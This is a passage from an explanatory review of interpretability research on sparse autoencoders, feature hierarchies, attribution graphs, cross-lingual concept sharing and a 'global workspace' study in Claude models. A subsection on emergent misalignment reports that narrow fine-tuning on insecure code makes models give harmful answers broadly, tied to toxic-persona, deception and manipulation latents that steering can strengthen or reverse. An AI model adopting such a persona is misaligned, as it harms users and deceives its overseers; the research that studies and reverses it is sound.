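Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for almost the reverse case, in which several children collapse into one parent latent. In their model, a parent such as "fruit" has a direction v, and each child has the direction v + αr, where r is its own perpendicular direction and α is the size of its distinctive part. When k children are active at once, the activation is

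x = k v + α (r₁ + … + r(k))

The penalty in this model is λ for each active latent, whatever its weight. One latent per child reconstructs x exactly and costs λk. A single latent for the parent costs λ, plus an error of α²k for the distinctive parts it leaves out. The two are equal at

λ = α² k / (k − 1)

and above this boundary the parent alone is cheaper. With α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.5 for two active children and 0.375 for three, and it approaches 0.25 as the number grows. With only one active child, the parent is never cheaper, since either option uses one latent and only the child's latent is exact. The boundary therefore applies to activations that represent several siblings together. The model also assumes that the "fruit" component is three times as strong for three fruits as for one, which may not be true of a language model.

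The code that most people would call hierarchical has one latent for "fruit" and one for each child's distinctive part. Its loss is λ(k + 1), which is λ more than coding the children directly. Zhang and colleagues also show that a parent with only some of its children never has a lower loss than both of the simpler codes. So an explicit hierarchy never has the lowest loss in this model, whatever the value of λ.

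Experiments by Zhang and colleagues support the formula on artificial data. Across 30 combinations of family size and α, the switch to the parent came within about 5% of the predicted λ. This test calculated the loss for each of the two codes directly, so it mainly confirms the algebra. When they trained TopK SAEs on 16 combinations, the switch came within one step of the predicted budget in 12 of them. The four failures all involved families of 16 children.

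A preregistered test on a real language model, Pythia-160m, failed. The test measured how often one latent was the strongest for all members of a WordNet family. The predicted correlation with the boundary was −0.6 or lower, but the actual correlation was +0.41. Much of this correlation came from family size, because one latent is more likely to be the strongest for many members of a small family by chance.

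Zhang and colleagues then developed a different measure of how well the SAE's directions match a parent compared with its children. They chose its form using 50 families and then applied it to new ones. With family size held constant, the correlation was −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, and groups of randomly chosen siblings didn't reproduce it. This is fair evidence for some family structure in the SAE, but weaker evidence for the theory, because the measure took a different form at each of the two layers, the signal was missing at layer 3, and they used family size as a proxy for the number of active children. Adding the parent's direction to the model's activations also shifted the model's answers by the same small amount as adding a child's. Zhang and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't predict the gaps that Chanin and colleagues found.

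### Do SAEs find basic units?

If the number and scope of latents depend on the size of the SAE, perhaps no size gives the right list. Leask and colleagues examined this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). A canonical list would be complete, and nothing on it would break down into smaller parts.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether SAEs are complete by inserting latents from a large SAE into a smaller one, a method it calls stitching. Some inserted latents improve the reconstruction, so they carry information that the small SAE missed. Others duplicate information it already had and can only replace existing latents. To test whether latents have parts, the paper trains a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first one's latents. The meta-SAE often breaks them down into interpretable parts. For example,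 it decomposes a latent for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

The meta-SAE result fits with absorption. A merged latent for labradors points along (p + c)/√2, so a meta-SAE that has learned p and c can recover the general concept absorbed into that latent. However, a meta-SAE is trained on the same kind of objective as an ordinary SAE, so the pieces it finds presumably depend on its size in the same way. The Einstein example shows that latents have internal structure, but it doesn't establish that "scientist" is a basic unit.

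Dorrell's analysis suggests that latents may keep splitting as an SAE grows, with no natural stopping point. If two latents fire on the same activation, a single new latent pointing straight at that activation would reconstruct it equally well with less total weight (1.41 instead of 2 if the original latents are perpendicular and each fires at strength 1). With enough latents, having one for every activation is an optimal solution. Splitting can stop earlier if the data has a simple shape. When Dorrell trained an SAE with 30 latents on points that formed a two-dimensional cross, it used only four, one for each arm. A language model's activations are unlikely to have such a simple shape. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing an SAE's size to suit the task or looking for basic units by other means.

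### SAEs with a hierarchy built in

Several groups have redesigned SAEs to preserve general latents. What these SAEs show about a network depends on which parts of the hierarchy the designers built in and which parts the SAE learned in training.

Matryoshka SAEs (Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) arrange the latents in nested groups, such as the first 96, the first 288 and so on up to the full set. Each group has to reconstruct the activation by itself, and the loss adds up all the errors, which discourages absorption of the parent latent. Suppose the first group contains only the "dog" latent, and the second adds a latent for labradors. If "dog" fires on a labrador, the first group leaves out c, for an error of 1. If "dog" stays silent because the labrador latent has absorbed it, the first group reconstructs nothing and its error is 2. With equal weights on the two groups, absorption adds 1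 to the error and saves 0.59λ, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is above about 1.7.

The designers choose the sizes of the groups and require the early latents to be useful without the later ones. Training determines what each latent represents, and the design does not link particular children to particular parents. Since the first group is in effect a very small SAE, Dorrell's result also suggests that its general latents will tilt towards their children.

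*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduces a hierarchical SAE, which builds the link between general and specific features into its architecture. Each general latent has its own small SAE, which works in a space of four or eight dimensions and contributes at most one specific latent at a time. The small SAE runs only if its general latent is active, so a specific latent (the child) can never fire without its general latent (the parent). The design copies the geometry of parents and steps that Park and colleagues proposed. The two levels, the fixed number of children and the firing rule are therefore assumptions, and only the concepts that the latents represent come from the data.

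Muchane and colleagues trained this SAE on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B. One general latent responded to marriage, and its child latents responded to divorce, engagement and weddings. The SAE showed less absorption than an ordinary SAE on the first-letter test. They also compared the eight strongest latents at the end of a sentence with those at the end of its translation. English and French shared about 3.8 of the eight on average, compared with 3.1 for an ordinary SAE, and the other five language pairs showed similar gains. These gains are a modest step towards more general latents. The marriage example and others like it show that some families of latents make sense, but they don't show how many do.

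**Matching pursuit SAEs** (Costa et al., 2025) select latents one at a time instead of all at once. The method finds the direction that best matches the activation, subtracts that part, and repeats this on the remainder. Each new direction therefore describes something the last one missed, so the sequence could run from general to specific. The method doesn't define levels or assign parents to latents.

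However, the procedure does not help if a merged latent already exists. For the activation p + c, the merged latent's diagonal direction matches better than p, so the method would choose it first and have nothing left to explain. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) compared several designs on GPT-2 small in *Tree SAE* and found that matching pursuit gave the best reconstructions but did worse than a plain TopK SAE on both splitting and absorption.

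**The Tree SAE** is Cao and colleagues' own design. Each latent has at most one parent and can fire only when its parent does. The latents in each layer of the tree, together with those above, have to reconstruct the activation. During training, the method moves children that haven't fired for more than ten million tokens to parents whose inputs the SAE still reconstructs poorly. The data therefore influences the tree's shape, but a parent's number of children reflects where the SAE needs more capacity as well as how many kinds of thing the parent covers.

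Cao and colleagues also showed that two latents firing together is poor evidence that one is a child, or more specific version, of the other. One of their latents responded mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning". A latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" fired only when the time latent did, so by the usual test it was a child of the time latent. But the time latent was only weakly active in those cases, and the two concepts were unrelated. Latents that fire on a large share of all tokens create many false parent-child pairs in the same way.

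Their additional test trains a probe to detect when the child latent is active and takes the probe's direction as the true direction of the child's concept. A pair passes if the parent's and child's directions both align with it. For a labrador, the true direction is (p + c)/√2, which has a cosine of 0.71 with both the parent direction p and the child direction c, so a genuine pair passes. The Tree SAE produced considerably more passing pairs than the other designs, while matching Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting. However, its training loss pushes latents towards passing this test, so the comparison partly measures whether the training worked as intended. Some of its pairs still failed, and many of its latents never fired.

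**Graph-structured SAEs** drop the assumption that a concept has only one parent. French cheese, for example, is both French and a cheese. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, describe an SAE in which each latent can have no parents, one or several. Their method evaluates whole sets of parents, so "French" and "cheese" together compete with each of them alone and with no parent. To accept a set, it requires that

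- all the parents are usually active when the child is,
- their combined contribution to the activation resembles the child's, and
- adding the child to its parents improves the reconstruction.

The criteria, their thresholds and a ban on circular chains of parents are built into the method, but the number of parents each latent has depends on the data. The graph shapes the next round of training, and the method then builds a new graph from the updated latents. These steps repeat until the graph and the latents settle.

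One step in each round reverses absorption. If a labrador latent points along (p + c)/√2 and fires with weight √2 while "dog" does not fire, the method splits the labrador latent's direction into a part along p and a remainder, and assigns the first part to "dog". Both latents then have weight 1, and the L1 total rises from 1.41 back to 2. But the method applies this step only after it has identified "dog" as the parent, which requires the two latents to fire together, so it would miss complete absorption. The second criterion also conflicts with the repair, since a child that has lost all of its parent's direction no longer resembles the parent. Shen and colleagues report that their method recovered every set of parents in an artificial example with a known graph, and found more reliable relations than earlier designs in real language models. Because training pushes the latents towards the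 criteria, agreement between the latents and the graph is weak evidence that the network has such a graph.

### What a meaningful hierarchy would require

Each of these groups evaluated its own design by its own standards. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) proposed a common list of seven requirements. Here is that list applied to a parent latent for "tennis" with children such as "tennis racket" and "tennis serve".

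| Requirement | What it means for "tennis" |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Each latent responds to images that have something in common |
| Hierarchical abstractness | The images for "tennis racket" are more alike than the images for "tennis" |
| Sibling similarity | The images for "tennis racket" resemble those for "tennis serve" |
| Activation implication | When "tennis racket" fires, "tennis" fires |
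| Activation dominance | When both fire, "tennis" is usually at least as strong |
| Frequent refinement | When "tennis" fires, at least one of its children often does |
| Conditional correlation | Among images where a child fires, "tennis" is stronger when the child is stronger |

Most of the scores are simple percentages or correlations. The one for interpretability is an average similarity between images, in which pairs that activate the latent strongly count for more:

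s = Σ a(x) a(y) sim(x, y) / Σ a(x) a(y)

The sums run over pairs of images x and y, a is the latent's activation scaled between 0 and 1, and sim is the cosine between the two images' activations in the network. The score for hierarchical abstractness is the share of parent-child pairs in which the child has the higher s. Grandien and colleagues checked this score on ImageNet, a photograph collection whose categories people have arranged in a hierarchy. The child had the higher s in 94% of pairs.

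They compared six kinds of SAE, each with about 6,100 latents, on three image representations. These came from CLIP, which learned to match images with captions; DINOv2, which learned from images alone; and the image patches inside Gemma 4, which handles both text and images. The hierarchical SAE comes with its own parents. For the other designs, they linked a parent to a child if the parent was active in at least 90% of the cases where the child was, giving more weight to cases where the child was strong. This rule leaves out any pair in which absorption is complete, so the scores describe only the remaining families.

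Even the plain TopK SAE did well on abstractness and sibling similarity. For CLIP, about 2,100 of its latents belonged to some family, nearly all of them at the top two levels. The SAE had learned related concepts at different levels of generality but didn't activate them consistently. Parents often fired without any of their children, and the activation strengths of parents and children didn't match.

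Grandien and colleagues call part of this problem soft absorption, in which the parent still fires but gets weaker as the child gets stronger. To see how this can arise in the dog example, suppose the labrador latent has tilted only partly towards "dog", with direction 0.5p + 0.87c. For a faint labrador, p + 0.5c, the weights that reconstruct it exactly are 0.71 for "dog" and 0.58 for "labrador". For a clear one, p + c, they are 0.42 and 1.15. The L1 total for the clear labrador is about 1.58, compared with 2 with no tilt and 1.41 with full absorption. In every design that produced a hierarchy, the parent's strength was negatively correlated with the children's in a substantial number of families.

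Matryoshka SAEs did better on the whole, but the two versions behaved differently. The version with nested groups of latents had less absorption, but its parents were hardly more general than its children. The other version nests the number of latents that may fire, so the SAE is trained to reconstruct each image from its 64 strongest latents, then from 128, and so on. On CLIP, this version placed about 3,300 latents in families, 1,100 of them at the third level or deeper. Part of this depth may be repetition, because about 1,700 of its latents had a sibling that fired on more than half of the images that activated either one, and latents did not become more specific below the second level.

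Matching pursuit SAEs produced no hierarchy for CLIP or DINOv2 and almost none for Gemma 4, because their latents rarely fired together in the required way.

The hierarchical SAE had the most surprising result. Its parent and child latents fired together consistently, as the design guarantees, but it scored close to 0 for hierarchical abstractness, while random pairs would score 0.5. In nearly every pair, the images that activated the child were less alike than those that activated the parent. The children could be more general than their parents, or they could respond to random mixtures of images, which would give the same score. Examples from Grandien and colleagues suggest the second explanation. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to them, and at least one child showed no recognizable concept.

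Some of the families that did make sense weren't based on a shared concept. One SAE for CLIP had a latent for birds that included angels. Another general latent covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, probably because captions use the word "pool" for all of them. An automatic score can't distinguish such groupings from general concepts, and Grandien and colleagues recommend that people also inspect the results.

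All of these results concern images, so they don't show that the same designs fail on text. The hierarchical SAE that Muchane and colleagues trained on Gemma 2-2B had up to 16,000 general latents, while the one in this comparison had 361. Because 32 of those 361 were active on each image, the average general latent fired on about 9% of images and may have been too broad to have clear subtypes. Applying the seven tests to the Gemma 2-2B SAE could show whether the design or the data caused the failure.

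## Whether one abstract feature serves many concrete cases

The latents of a sparse autoencoder don't reliably show whether a network has general features, because the training objective tends to merge or split features. Another approach is to consider how the network would use a general feature. If a network has a single feature for "opposite of", that feature should be active for questions about both "small" and "hot", in both English and Chinese. Changing it should change the answer in all of these cases.

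Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, give the first of these requirements a formal version. If f(x) is the network's representation of a concept in the input x, then

f(t(x)) = f(x)

for every change t that leaves the concept alone, such as a translation or a new question format. A latent that fires on all text would pass this test, so the representation also has to differ between concepts. The condition also says nothing about whether the model uses the representation, so the second requirement needs interventions.

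### How an attribution graph works

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied both tests to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Its main tool was the attribution graph, a diagram showing which latents contributed to a particular answer and by how much. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), explains the method.

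The researchers begin by training a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles an SAE, but it predicts what the network's MLP components will add instead of rebuilding the activation it receives. Each latent reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output there and at every later layer:

m(ℓ) ≈ Σ D(k→ℓ) z(k)

The sum is over all layers k up to ℓ, z(k) contains the strengths of the latents that read at layer k, and D(k→ℓ) contains the directions they write at layer ℓ. The two papers call these latents features. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million of them.

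Replacing the network's MLPs with the transcoder gives a rough copy of the network. For an 18-layer test model, the best copy chose the same next token 50% of the time, on prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add the copy's errors back in. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information the model takes from each earlier token. The corrected copy then matches the original exactly on that prompt, and the direct effect of a latent s on a later latent t is a simple product:

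edge(s → t) = z(s) · w(s → t)

Here w(s → t) is the combined weight of all direct paths from s to t. The edges into t add up, and t fires if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a latent that promotes the word "Austin" has a threshold of 3 and receives 2 from a latent for Texas and 1.5 from one for capitals. Neither input would be enough alone, but their sum of 3.5 activates it.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so an algorithm removes those with little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behavior that the graph explains by about 20%. The researchers then group latents with similar meanings by hand.

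The graph describes the copy, so conclusions drawn from it about the original model are hypotheses. The researchers test them by weakening or strengthening groups of latents in the original model. They note that some agreement with the graph is automatic, because their interventions fix the activations in the layers up to the point of the edit. They therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's final answer.

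### From Dallas to Austin by way of Texas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which combined with latents for capitals to promote "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas latents weakened, the latents that promote capitals barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the latents that promote capitals, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

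To make the swap, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and collected the latents for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Some swaps needed a stronger intervention, all of them to places that weren't US states.

The graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so the model seems to use both the two-step route and a memorized association.

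The swap is consistent with a single "capital of" operation that works on any state, but it doesn't prove that one exists. The California latents might promote "Sacramento" by themselves, with the word "capital" only selecting among the things the model associates with California. The part shared across states would then be much smaller than a general lookup. Ruling this out requires testing the same replacement with several different operations. Anthropic researchers ran this kind of experiment on later models.

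A stronger example of reuse comes from arithmetic. When the model computes 36 + 59, one latent responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The same latent fires in a table of astronomical measurements where the next entry has to end in 5. It also fires in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the publication year, 1995, is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this latent with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. These contexts look so different that a memorized phrase can't explain the pattern.

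### One meaning in several languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 latents in the groups they labeled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after pruning. The count of 20 is less striking than it seems, because the researchers chose these groups for looking multilingual.

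The interventions are better evidence. When the researchers replaced the latents for antonyms in all three languages with latents for synonyms from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question. Replacing the latents for size with latents for heat gave the opposite of "hot" in each language, and replacing the latents that track the language of the text changed the language of the answer. The operation, the word it applies to and the output language can therefore be changed separately, at least in this question. But the synonym swap used six times the normal activation and began to work only at about four times, so the edits pushed the model well outside its usual range.

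To find out how general the pattern was, they collected paragraphs on many topics with French and Chinese translations. For each layer they compared the set A of latents active anywhere in a paragraph with the set B for its translation:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If 300 latents are active in the English text and 200 in the French, and 100 of these are active in both, the overlap is 100/400, or 0.25. The baseline was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. The first and last layers used mostly language-specific latents, and overlap was greatest in the middle layers. Names and numerals that stay the same in translation can't easily explain this pattern, because their effect should be strongest in the early layers, where overlap was low. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between languages with different alphabets.

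*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu et al., 2024) found a similar pattern by comparing whole activations. Inputs with the same meaning in different languages had similar activations in the intermediate layers. The logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate activation by the unembedding vectors as though it came from the last layer, tended to decode these activations into words from the language that dominated the model's training. Interventions in English also changed the model's behavior on inputs in other languages.

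They reported comparable effects for images in LLaVA and for sound in SALMONN, two models that process these inputs alongside text. The case for a shared space is weaker here because some sharing follows from the design. LLaVA attaches an image encoder to a language model already trained on text, and training has to bring images into a form that the language model can use.

Whether such models "think in English" depends on what the phrase means. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same latents handle several languages but connect more strongly to English output words. Output in other languages relies more on an extra step that selects the language. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a multilingual representation with English as the default output.

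### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call the published cases existence proofs and a biased sample, because the method succeeded on those cases. The results therefore show that this model can use one representation for many cases, but not how often it does so.

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them, but each latent fired on only some. The latents also seemed to become more specific as the transcoder grew, much as SAE latents split, so the researchers group latents by hand. The "Texas" in the graph is such a group, and one of its latents responds to law and government in Texas.

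Because of this splitting, Lindsey and colleagues treat the sharing they measured as a lower bound. But grouping latents by hand can overstate the sharing if a researcher combines latents that the network treats differently. Testing the group as a whole doesn't rule this out, because an edit to the group can succeed even if only a few of its latents produce the effect.

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a library that builds attribution graphs for popular open-weight models, so outside researchers can repeat this kind of work without access to Claude.

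### Following a feature from layer to layer

A concept that is present in layers 10 and 20 may have persisted, or the network may have computed it again, and this affects what counts as one feature. Since each layer only adds to the activation, a direction written at layer 10 will still be there at layer 20 unless something cancels it.

The simplest approach, feature matching, is to train a separate SAE for each layer and pair latents that have similar directions or fire on the same tokens. Matching by direction fails if the network represents the concept in a different direction in another layer. Matching by activity can still work in that case, but it can also pair different concepts that usually occur together, as the latents for time and for political parties did in the Tree SAE study.

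A crosscoder avoids the matching step by using one list of latents for several layers at once. Each latent has a single strength z(j) but a separate direction d(j, ℓ) for each layer, and training minimizes

Σ ‖h(ℓ) − Σ z(j) d(j, ℓ)‖² + λ Σ z(j) Σ ‖d(j, ℓ)‖

where the outer sum in the first term, and the last sum in the second, run over layers. The lengths of a latent's directions show where the concept is present. If they are near 0 up to layer 6, near 1 from layers 7 to 20 and near 0 again afterwards, the concept appears at layer 7 and fades after layer 20. But the lengths would be the same whether the network kept the concept or recomputed it at every layer.

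The cross-layer transcoder has a related problem. Its training penalty depends on the combined length of everything a latent writes. Suppose an MLP component adds the same unit-length contribution in each of four layers. Four separate latents would have a total length of 4, while a single latent writing to all four layers would have a length of √4 = 2. Training therefore favors the single latent, even if the network recomputes the concept four times. This makes the graphs much simpler, but it means that a single node isn't evidence of a single computation. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the transcoder may reproduce the network's activations by a different mechanism. They predicted the effects of an edit reasonably well a few layers later, but much less well many layers later.

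Researchers can intervene on a network to tell whether a concept persists across layers or is recomputed. If they delete the concept at layer 10 and it returns at layer 15, a later component must have rebuilt it from other information.

### Concept vectors and the limits of invariance

In the French version of the antonym question, one important step seems to work by changing which tokens the model attends to. Attribution graphs can't explain this step because they treat attention patterns as fixed. Opiełka and colleagues studied attention heads directly in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

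Their prompts contained a few examples of a relation, such as "hot" and "cold", followed by a new word for the model to pair in the same way. Earlier work had found that adding up the outputs of certain attention heads gives a function vector, which can make a model carry out the task on a prompt with no examples. Researchers usually choose the heads by activation patching, which means restoring one head's output in a run with scrambled examples and measuring how much the probability of the right answer recovers.

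Function vectors were not very abstract. Those for antonyms were similar in English and French, but those for multiple-choice questions formed a separate cluster, whether the questions were about antonyms or categories. Using a mixture of formats to choose the attention heads hardly helped, since 89 of the top 100 heads stayed the same.

Opiełka and colleagues therefore selected heads by how well their outputs grouped prompts by concept. They measured how similar each head's outputs were for every pair of prompts, then calculated the rank correlation between these similarities and a table with 1 for pairs that share a concept and 0 for the rest. They added up the outputs of the three heads with the highest correlations to get a concept vector. Vectors for the same concept had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions, and vectors for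 different concepts were less alike.

Some of this is a result of selection, because the researchers chose three heads out of thousands for how well they separated these concepts. Steering is a more independent test. The researchers mixed antonym pairs and translation pairs in one prompt, so that either task could be right, and added a vector for antonyms. Concept vectors taken from French or multiple-choice prompts moved the model towards antonyms more reliably than function vectors from the same sources. But the concept vectors had to be scaled to ten times their normal size, and they had little effect when the prompt had no examples.

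The concept vector was sometimes correct when the model's answer was wrong. Opiełka and colleagues compare this to knowing the answer to an exam question but not which letter to mark. An abstract representation can therefore be present and have some influence while more specific mechanisms determine the model's output.

Opiełka and colleagues found no invariant vector for "previous" and "next". One version of the task used known lists, as in "Monday" to "Tuesday". The other asked for the item just before or after a marker in a row of letters or words. The activations grouped by the type of material (known lists, letters or words) rather than by direction. The first version requires recalling an item from memory and the second requires copying it from the prompt, but this difference may not fully explain the result. Open and multiple-choice antonym tasks differ in the same way, and their vectors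 still kept much of their similarity. The negative result covers only linear representations, though the researchers connect it to the models' difficulty in generalizing on puzzles with strings of letters.

### Inferring a hidden rule

Words such as "opposite" occur constantly in training text, but Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, tested a variable that the model has to infer during the task. On each trial, a person or model saw one of four nonsense words, such as "baf", and chose left or right. A correct choice earned $25 or $5, and a wrong one earned nothing. From time to time, the correct answers for all four words reversed without warning. Someone who has grasped that there are two contexts can reverse every answer after a single mistake, while someone who has memorized four separate answers has to relearn each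 one.

Zeng and Wang classified a session as showing inference if the answers on the first new word after that mistake were better than chance. In these sessions, people recovered to more than 90% accuracy and models to about 80%. They see this as a shared mechanism, but they classified sessions using the same trial on which the recovery appears, so a sharp rise there is partly guaranteed. The frequency of inference is more informative. Models' sessions met the criterion less often than people's, and among open-weight models the rate rose with size, with a correlation of 0.83 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

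They then asked whether the hidden context had a general representation. Suppose h(1, left) is the average activation in context 1 when the response is "left". The parallelism score is essentially a cosine:

cos( h(1, left) − h(2, left), h(1, right) − h(2, right) )

The score is 1 if the model adds the same "context" direction whatever the response, and near 0 if it uses an unrelated pattern for every combination. For a second measure, researchers train a classifier to tell the contexts apart under some conditions, such as trials with the larger reward, and test it under others. Both measures are stricter than ordinary decoding, which can succeed even if the model uses a separate code for each case.

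In sessions with inference, the context had this more general form mainly in the middle and higher layers, while the identity of the nonsense word was clear from the lower layers on. Zeng and Wang compare this to published recordings from the human hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. Their own participants took the test online, which provided behavioral data but no brain recordings.

Two training experiments connect the geometry to performance. Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on sequences from the task raised the parallelism score by about 33% and the classifier measure by about 13%. Training the higher layers directly towards the abstract geometry made inference 2.7 times as common. This is evidence that the geometry helps, but training changes many weights at once, so it is a less specific test than editing a single direction. These models also form a shared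 context variable only sometimes, and smaller models do so less often.

### When narrow training shifts a broad trait

If one feature serves many situations, changing it for one situation should affect the others. Emergent misalignment may be an example of this. Researchers found in 2025 that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

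*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes this misalignment to latents for "misaligned personas", especially one for a "toxic persona". Incorrect examples from many domains activated these latents. Strengthening the toxic persona latent made the model's answers more harmful, and weakening it made them less so. Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data, even data unrelated to safety, reversed the misalignment. A shared feature would explain why misalignment spreads between domains and why unrelated data can reverse it. If bad code and bad medical advice both use the toxic persona latent, training on either could strengthen it for both. If each domain had its own feature, training on code would not affect medical advice.

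Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared SAE latents in four open-weight models before and after misaligned fine-tuning. Latents related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger, while those related to safety and the assistant's identity became weaker. Steering a single latent made originally aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers, and steering could also return misaligned models to nearly their original behavior. The researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to the latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Several different latents had large effects, so misalignment looks more like a set of related features than a single one.

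A direction found in a misaligned model might only describe the effects of fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting persona directions before any misaligned training and comparing them with an equal number of random directions. The paper argues that the training uses something already present in the model, which would help explain why different narrow tasks produce such similar changes.

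In a competing account, fine-tuning strengthens a bad character and also damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a test to distinguish the two accounts. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while also training it to preserve its original questionnaire answers in the role of each persona. If the assistant still became harmful while the other personas stayed distinct, a shift towards a harmful persona would be enough to explain the effect.

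### A workspace for concepts the model can put into words

The Dallas experiment left open whether a state's representation feeds a general lookup or simply carries its own capital with it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested this in Claude models from late 2025. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction for each vocabulary item at each layer. Like Sakata and colleagues, they averaged Jacobians, but theirs measure the effect of an intermediate activation on the final one:

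J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The average covers 1,000 prompts, positions t in the text, and all positions t′ from t onward. Combining J(ℓ) with the unembedding vector for "spider" gives the direction at layer ℓ that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce "spider" now or later. The researchers call such directions lens vectors.

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" produced a strong reading for "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" vectors in the activation, leaving the rest unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, swaps made the expected new answer the most likely one in 54% of trials for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect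 earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17%. The two swaps should take effect at the same depth if the "ant" vector worked only because it contained some of the answer "6".

The most important experiment on reuse applied one replacement to many operations. The prompts asked for the capital of France, the language most people speak there, its continent and so on. In each, the researchers swapped the representation of France for that of China in the same way. If one representation serves all these uses, each answer should change to the right one for China, and in this example they did. Across countries, months, animals and number words, with four operations for each, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded when the swaps were made at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. The swaps tended to fail where the original concept had a weak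 lens reading to begin with.

The researchers then built a separate vector for each intermediate concept from average activations, without using the lens. They split each vector into a combination of up to 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The combination usually accounted for only 10% to 15% of the vector's variance. The table gives the results of swapping each part on 90 questions.

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
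|---|---|
| Lens vectors for the two concepts | 60% |
| The part made of lens vectors | 61% |
| The rest | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's lens vectors held at their original values | 6% |

The last two rows are evidence that later layers rebuild a concept, because most of the effect of "the rest" depends on those layers converting it into the lens form.

A model can use that form for several tasks without using it for every task that needs the same information. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped its representation of "Spanish" for "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed a French sentence in the middle of the Spanish text.

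Gurnee and colleagues call the set of activations made from a few lens vectors a workspace. The name comes from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to many separate processes. They base the comparison on several measurements:

- Meaningful readings appear only in a band of layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model.
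- About 25 lens vectors are active at a time, and they explain less than 10% of the variance in the activations.
- MLP components amplify lens vectors about ten times as strongly as random directions in the middle layers, and a small set of attention heads passes them between tokens.
- Suppressing the ten strongest lens vectors at each position reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero at the highest setting, but hardly affected tasks such as classifying sentiment.

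They don't claim that the model reproduces the whole architecture the theory ascribes to the brain. A transformer has no feedback loops within a single pass through its layers, and they did not find clearly separate processors competing for access. They also take no position on whether the model has experiences. *J-Space*, an outside explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experience.

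Anthropic invited outside commentaries, including Dehaene and Naccache's *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the neuroscientific theory of a global workspace, and they exchanged several rounds of questions with Anthropic while the study was still changing. Their questions influenced some later findings, so the commentary is more like an extended review than an independent replication.

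The lens can also miss a concept that has no single-word name, because it assigns one vector to each vocabulary item. The hidden context in Zeng and Wang's task has no such name, so a model could use it for all four nonsense words without producing a clear reading.

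## Matching a high-level algorithm to the network's computation

Attribution graphs start from a network's latents and sketch the steps behind a single answer. Causal abstraction instead starts from an algorithm that would solve the task and tests whether some of the network's activations behave like the algorithm's variables.

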